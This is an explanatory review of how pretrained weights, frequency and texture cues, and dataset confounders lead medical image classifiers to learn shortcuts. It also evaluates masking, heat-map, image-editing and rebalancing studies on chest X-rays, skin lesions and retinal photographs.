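The shared starting weights had a clear effect on the trained first layer and almost none on the last block. But ResNet-50's first layer also changed little when it started from random weights. A filter can therefore remain after training because a large network can learn the task without changing it, rather than because the filter is useful.

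Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from the scale of the weights rather than the features they encode. Raghu and colleagues drew random weights with the same average and spread as the ImageNet weights in each layer, which keeps their scale but destroys the filters. With 10,000 retinal photographs, ordinary random weights gave an AUC of 93.3 percent, rescaled ones 94.4 and ImageNet weights 94.8, so scale alone provided about three quarters of the gain.

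*Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) compared ImageNet and RadImageNet weights on seven medical datasets. The ImageNet network changed less during fine-tuning. Many of its first-layer filters resembled Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. A Gabor filter responds to stripes of a certain width and direction. If its stripes repeat every four pixels, it responds most strongly to patterns that repeat 56 times across a 224-pixel image. The RadImageNet filters were fuzzier, and fuzzy filters respond more to gradual changes. This contrast between the filters fits the difference in learning priority.

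After fine-tuning on the same scans, the two networks' features were even less alike, yet the networks tended to make the same mistakes. If two networks are each right on 90 percent of images and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82 percent of images (0.9² + 0.1²). The fine-tuned networks agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that both may have learned similar misleading cues, though some images may be hard for any network.

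The amount a network's features changed did not correlate with its AUC gain from pretraining in any layer. ImageNet weights gave the best AUC on six of the seven datasets. On lymph node tissue, the best results were 94.4 percent with ImageNet and 89.7 percent with RadImageNet, so choosing RadImageNet for robustness can lower accuracy. The low learning rate may explain part of the gap, since the researchers recommend a higher one for RadImageNet.

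Small changes to early layers can also matter a lot. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) fine-tuned image-generating transformers, then restored one block of layers at a time to its ImageNet weights. The first block had changed less than the deeper ones, but restoring it did by far the most damage. Rescaled random weights, which helped in 2019, gave worse images than ordinary random weights. These networks generate scans rather than diagnose them, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. Still, the result is a reason to measure learning priority again after fine-tuning, as the 2024 experiment did, rather than infer it from how little the weights changed.

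### Frequency shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet classifiers also learn to recognise some ImageNet classes from a few frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) call a small set of frequencies a frequency shortcut if a network can recognise a class from that set alone.

Testing every combination of frequencies is impossible, so they searched in six stages. They first divided the spectrum into large patches, kept a random 60 percent of them, and measured the network's loss for each class on training images that contained only those frequencies. They repeated this with 500 random selections and passed the best ones for each class to the next stage, which used smaller patches. After six stages, about 5 percent of the frequencies remained (0.6⁶ = 0.047). The search took 220 hours for a ResNet-18, and they estimate that an older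 method that removes one frequency at a time would take 8,500 hours.

The table shows the number of classes, out of 1,000, in which each network recognised more than a given share of the test images using only these frequencies. CCT is a transformer that also uses convolution.

| Network | More than 10% | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
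| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Weak frequency shortcuts were common in both CNNs and transformers, but very strong ones were rare. The counts are probably too low because a random search can miss the best combination.

The strongest case was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66 percent of ordinary window screens and 94 percent of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that in such cases the network relies mostly on these frequencies. But the filter may create a mesh-like pattern, and the measure doesn't account for how often filtered pictures of other objects are also classified as "window screen". The test also measures the network's sensitivity to these frequencies, not its reliance on them.

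The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when tested on new or damaged photographs. They did worse on those classes when tested on paintings, cartoons and toys, and about the same on sketches. Wang and colleagues explain that noise and blur leave much of an object's texture in place, while a cartoon replaces it. The better results on photographs are weak evidence that the shortcuts help, because the same classes were already easier on ImageNet's own test images. The worse results on paintings and cartoons are stronger evidence that the shortcuts hurt there, because the networks did worse on classes that had been easier to begin with.

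CCT had the most frequency shortcuts, but it was also more robust to image damage (57.7 against 48.9 percent) than a ResNet-50 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so it apparently learned other features as well.

### High frequencies and texture

Wang and colleagues describe frequency shortcuts as a cause of texture bias. The two overlap because fur, fabric and grain contain a lot of fine detail. But frequency describes only scale, and textures can also be coarse. The patches on a giraffe, for example, are a texture with a fairly low frequency. Moving the camera twice as far from a cat doubles the spatial frequency of its fur in the image but doesn't change the kind of texture.

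Sharp outlines also need high frequencies. A row of black and white stripes with hard edges is the sum

$$\sin x + \tfrac13 \sin 3x + \tfrac15 \sin 5x + \dots$$

apart from a constant factor and the average brightness. Without the later terms, the edges blur. Filtering ImageNet therefore weakened fine contours as well as fine textures, and the robustness it produced can't show that the original network relied on texture.

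Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured how closely the frequencies a network relies on are related to its shape bias. They added noise to one frequency band at a time and asked 14 people and 76 networks to name the object. Noise disrupted people's recognition only in a band about one octave wide, in which the highest frequency is double the lowest. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide and extended to both higher and lower frequencies. Networks with narrower bands tended to have more shape bias, and the band's width, centre and noise sensitivity together explained 51 percent of the differences in shape bias. However, adversarial training widened the band, even though it usually raises shape bias.

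Sensitivity to high frequencies isn't always a weakness, either. Gavrikov and Keuper tested their 48 ResNet-50s on images with only the high frequencies left, and were surprised to find that the networks that kept more of their accuracy also tended to generalise better.

A preference for low frequencies, like the one RadImageNet gives, can also lead to shortcuts. This is clearest in images that consist mostly of texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks from random weights on images of textures such as fabrics, ground surfaces and bowel tissue under a microscope. The networks relied mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers attribute to shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both training and test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the tissue from 84 to 88 percent,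 because the network had been using broad differences in brightness instead of useful fine texture.

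## Where diagnosis needs texture and where models read the wrong region

Fine texture was useful evidence in the bowel tissue that Şirin and colleagues studied, and colour can matter just as much in diagnosis. Dermatologists treat several colours within one mole as a warning sign of melanoma. But Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, found that classifiers also associated coloured patches in the pictures with harmless moles. These patches are a shortcut because they help only where photographers use them in the same way, whereas a mole's own colours should be informative at any clinic.

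A model may use the wrong cue because of its pretrained weights or its medical training data. A flawed test can also make a model look better or worse than it is. Researchers have to train from different weights on the same images to show that the weights are responsible, as Juodelyte and colleagues did with ImageNet and RadImageNet. To show that the data are responsible, they have to find the misleading cue in the training images or vary how strongly it correlates with the disease, and few studies test both the weights and the data.

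### Colour and texture in five medical datasets

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression test on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on each dataset, then weakened one cue at a time. Because the number of classes varies, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images as 1:

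$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Removing colour caused a large loss in most of the datasets but made no difference to ChestMNIST, whose X-rays are already grey. Smoothing the texture caused moderate losses on PathMNIST (bowel tissue) and BloodMNIST (blood cells), but little loss on RetinaMNIST (retinal photographs) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions). Shuffling pieces of the image generally did less harm than it had with everyday photographs.

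Texture mattered least on the two datasets where the network performed worst. Its accuracy, averaged over classes, was 54 percent on DermaMNIST and 44 percent on RetinaMNIST, compared with above 98 percent on PathMNIST and BloodMNIST. RetinaMNIST has five classes, so guessing would give 20 percent. The network had learned little that smoothing could remove, so its small drop in accuracy doesn't show that texture is unimportant in retinal disease.

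The loss from removing colour is ambiguous too. On tissue images, a network may use a hospital's stain as well as the colour of the cells. Burgert and colleagues did not vary the link between colour and disease, so their experiment measures reliance on colour without showing whether that reliance is a mistake.

Repeating the test with ImageNet weights gave much the same overall pattern, but the network became more sensitive to scrambled shape on BloodMNIST and to smoothed texture on PathMNIST. This comparison can show an effect of the weights, and that effect differed in direction between the two datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ImageNet weights bring a fixed preference for texture to medical imaging.

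### What training for shape can remove

Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, asked whether a stronger shape bias would help in dermatology. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on close-up photographs of skin lesions from ISIC and the much smaller D7P collection. Here, "texture" means structures such as dots, streaks and the pigment network, and "shape" means the lesion's size and outline.

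The researchers made versions of the photographs that kept only one or two cues. Scrambling all the pixels left only colour, for example, and a black-and-white mask of the lesion left only shape. When they trained and tested networks on each version, colour was the most useful single cue. Texture was more useful than shape on ISIC, but the reverse was true on D7P. Removing colour hurt performance less than its usefulness as a single cue suggested, apparently because texture and shape together are more informative than either alone.

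They then compared lesion images with ordinary photographs by changing the waves that make up each image. One version kept each wave's strength (amplitude) but took its position (phase) from random noise. The other kept the positions, which carry most of the information about outlines, and randomised the strengths. The table shows accuracy after retraining on each version. Imagenette and Imagewoof are subsets of ImageNet, and Imagewoof contains only dogs.

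| Dataset | Unaltered | Wave strengths only | Wave positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, eight diagnoses | 85.9% | 52.9% | 69.3% |
| D7P, five diagnoses | 69.1% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Imagenette | 97.8% | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Imagewoof | 92.5% | 26.9% | 81.5% |

Lucieri and colleagues conclude that skin lesion classifiers depend heavily on both wave strengths and wave positions, while photograph classifiers depend mainly on wave positions. The results with wave strengths alone are weak support for this. *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the images in the 2019 ISIC collection show ordinary moles. On a similar mix, a network that always answered "mole" would score about 50 percent, close to the 52.9 percent in the table. Imagenette has ten classes of similar size, so 50.3 percent there is about five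 times the score from guessing.

The last column is better evidence. Randomising the wave strengths lowered scores by 17 points on ISIC and 24 on D7P, but only 6 on Imagenette and 11 on Imagewoof. The strengths therefore seem to add diagnostic information, at least in combination with outlines. Some robustness methods randomise wave strengths to make networks rely on shape. Lucieri and colleagues argue that this can remove information a dermatologist would want, and they report that moving away from a shape bias improved some of their classifiers.

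### When one sign of melanoma is missing

A network that relies on a cue may still be able to learn the task without it. Bolelli and colleagues concealed one sign of melanoma at a time in about 46,000 training images and retrained a CNN on each version. The CNN trained on the original images reached an AUC of 0.967 on held-out ISIC photographs. The AUC fell to 0.961 with lesion borders covered, 0.956 with the images in grey, and 0.945 with every lesion made symmetrical. Networks may therefore use colour when it is available but be able to largely replace it when it is not. Reimers found that the melanoma classifiers in that study used asymmetry and border but not the colour sign that dermatologists look for.

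Bolelli and colleagues challenged the claim that ISIC teaches networks to use irrelevant details, such as rulers and ink marks. The claim rests partly on an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, who covered the lesions with black boxes and still got an AUC of 0.774. But a box can show roughly how large the lesion is. Bolelli and colleagues trained two networks only on lesion masks, which show no skin or colour, and got AUCs of 0.802 and 0.850. The black-box result may therefore partly reflect lesion size, which would be a flaw in the test rather than in the training data.

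On photographs from a hospital in Modena, however, their own network's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.798. Few of these photographs contain rulers or ink, so the drop could come from shortcuts learned from ISIC. It could also come from differences in cameras and patients. The experiment can't separate these causes because the artifacts, cameras and patients all changed at once.

### Chest X-rays with the lungs hidden

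In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the relevant region more systematically, in chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They made four altered versions of 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Two versions hid the lungs, one following their outline and the other using a box around them. The other two hid everything outside the outline or the box.

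For each version, they took a DenseNet-121 with ImageNet weights and trained only its last block of layers and its final layer. They then tested every network on every version.

Networks trained and tested on the same version of the images did well throughout. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with a box over the lungs, the lowest AUC for any of the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple baseline model trained only on the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the image outside the box must contain diagnostic information beyond these three facts.

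Some of that information could be legitimate, because hiding the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, and an effusion can extend outside the outline. To find out how much a doctor could still see, the researchers showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images with the lungs hidden contained 35 cases of the five conditions. The resident found two, both in images masked along the outline, and one was an enlarged heart. This was a single reader, who also found many complete X-rays difficult without knowing the direction of the beam. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the networks' success came mainly from signs that doctors recognise.

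For all five conditions, the networks trained on full X-rays did better on X-rays without the lungs than on the lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, their AUC was near or below 0.5 for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis.

The test probably exaggerates this contrast, because two lungs on a black background look less like a normal X-ray than an X-ray with two holes in it does. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's features for each altered image with those for the full image, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in feature space. The average similarity was 0.90 without lungs and 0.76 with lungs only. Accuracy also recovered considerably when they showed the network the whole box around the lungs. This could mean that the network uses the area between the lungs, or that the image just looks more like a normal X-ray.

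The networks trained and tested on the same mask avoid this problem, so they are the better evidence. Their results show that PadChest contains cues outside the lungs that predict disease. Because every network started from the same ImageNet weights, the results don't show whether those weights made the networks more likely to use the cues.

### Why the eye results look sound

The retinal photographs came from Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 images taken with three cameras. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors look mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and at a hollow in it called the cup. A cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma, but a large disc by itself doesn't.

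The table gives the AUC for networks trained and tested on the same version of the photographs, and for the same networks on full photographs from another collection, AIROGS.

| What the training images showed | Chákṣu, same version | AIROGS, full photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 | 0.52 |
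| Everything except the box | 0.44 | 0.49 |

In the Chákṣu column, the network does best with the disc alone and performs close to chance without it, as one would hope. However, this kind of masking can only reveal shortcuts outside the hidden region.

Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the optic disc in the glaucoma images and left the healthy images unchanged. For the network trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0, meaning that it ranked every glaucoma image above every healthy one, although the disease looked no different. The network was using the size of the disc, or at least of the opening in the mask. Relying on disc size could cause errors in groups whose discs are typically larger or smaller. The masks have sharp edges that make size easy to detect, so the result doesn't prove that the network trained on full photographs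 also uses size.

The networks in the lower four rows were not trained on full photographs, so their low scores in the AIROGS column reflect both a new collection and an unfamiliar kind of image. Only the first row isolates the effect of the new collection. In the same test on chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the network trained on full images had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.62 for pneumonia, well below its results on PadChest.

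### What heat maps cannot show

The researchers also made heat maps with SHAP, a method that covers parts of an image and measures how the network's answer changes. For an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart in one X-ray and a pacemaker in another. The pacemaker is easy to recognise as a shortcut because it often accompanies heart disease but isn't a sign of an enlarged heart. In X-rays without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edge where nobody could see a reason for the prediction.

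On the retinal photographs, the maps highlighted the disc and the edge of the picture, which differs between cameras. A highlighted disc might falsely reassure a doctor, because the map looks the same whether the network compares the cup with the disc or only measures the disc. It shows where a cue is, not which property of it matters. It can also miss a cue spread over the whole image, like the noise that Juodelyte and colleagues added to scans. *RoentMod* cites evidence that some gradient-based heat maps have a more basic problem, in that they hardly change when researchers replace the network's weights with random ones.

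### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Editing an X-ray can test whether a model relies on a particular cue without blacking out any of the image. Adding one finding with the X-ray editor *RoentMod* changed every tested model's predictions for other diseases, but how to interpret this depends on how much else the edits changed.

Two radiologists examined 800 edited X-rays and judged about 93 percent of them realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99 percent of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, because the editor added them less reliably.

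The editor also added unrequested findings. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 percent of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50 percent of those meant to show each of the other conditions. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in these images may be right. The researchers compared the predictions with how often the radiologists saw each pair of findings together, which helps, but part of the apparent shortcut use still comes from the test itself. The test also can't show whether pretrained weights contributed, because the models also differ in their data and training.

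The researchers then used edited X-rays as a remedy. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real X-rays from the American NIH collection and 136,000 artificial ones. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing DenseNet-121 trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with artificial images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
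| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains on PadChest were mostly between one and three points, with a large gain for hernia and a slight loss for lung mass. Fewer shortcuts may not be the only reason for the gains, because the image generator was trained on a Boston hospital's X-rays and its pictures added information that the comparison network never had. Training a third network on the same number of artificial X-rays, without the controlled edits, would help separate the two effects.

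The new network also learned a shortcut. Each edited image was meant to show only one finding, and the network tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card, so all 160,000 would take at most about 89 hours.

### Rebalancing and disentanglement

If the confounder is recorded for each training image, less demanding remedies are available. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared several of them on chest X-rays and cross-sectional retinal scans. For the X-rays, the task was to detect effusion and the confounder was the patient's sex. For the retinal scans, the task was to find drusen, which are small deposits, and the confounder was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of frequencies. In both datasets, 95 percent of the training images followed the link between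 confounder and disease.

The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats the exceptions until they are as common as the rest. Disentanglement changes the network instead. Its backbone produces two numbers for the disease, $z_1$, and two for the confounder, $z_2$, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. One version of $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only when they are independent. Another, called MINE, trains an extra network to estimate the dependence. The adversarial method has no separate pairs, and penalises the backbone when a second classifier can identify the confounder from its features.

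The table gives the AUC in percent on test images that reverse the link, and the training time in minutes on one graphics card.

| Method | X-rays, link reversed | X-rays, minutes | Retinal scans, link reversed | Retinal scans, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 46 | 6 | 74 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 2 | 90 | 6 |
| Adversarial | 64 | 19 | 93 | 11 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 14 | 88 | 11 |
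| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85 | 3 | 98 | 10 |
| MINE | 85 | 52 | 97 | 76 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The best methods did one point better, which is less than the variation between training runs. Disentanglement added more on the retinal scans. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify the filter from the disease numbers in 80 percent of those scans, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 55 percent.

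All the medical networks in this comparison were ResNet-18s that started from random weights, so the AUC of 46 without a remedy came from the link in the medical training data, not from ImageNet. The experiment didn't test whether the remedies would work equally well on a network that starts from ImageNet weights and may already have a detector for the confounder.

Rebalancing would also be harder with the small datasets common in medicine. If 95 percent of 500 scans follow the link, only 25 are exceptions, and each would have to appear 19 times as often as an ordinary scan to balance the two groups. A network could memorise those 25 patients instead of learning the disease. The remedies also address only recorded confounders. In the UrbanCars experiment, suppressing one shortcut strengthened another, so a network balanced for patient sex might rely more on the lettering in the corner of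 the X-ray.
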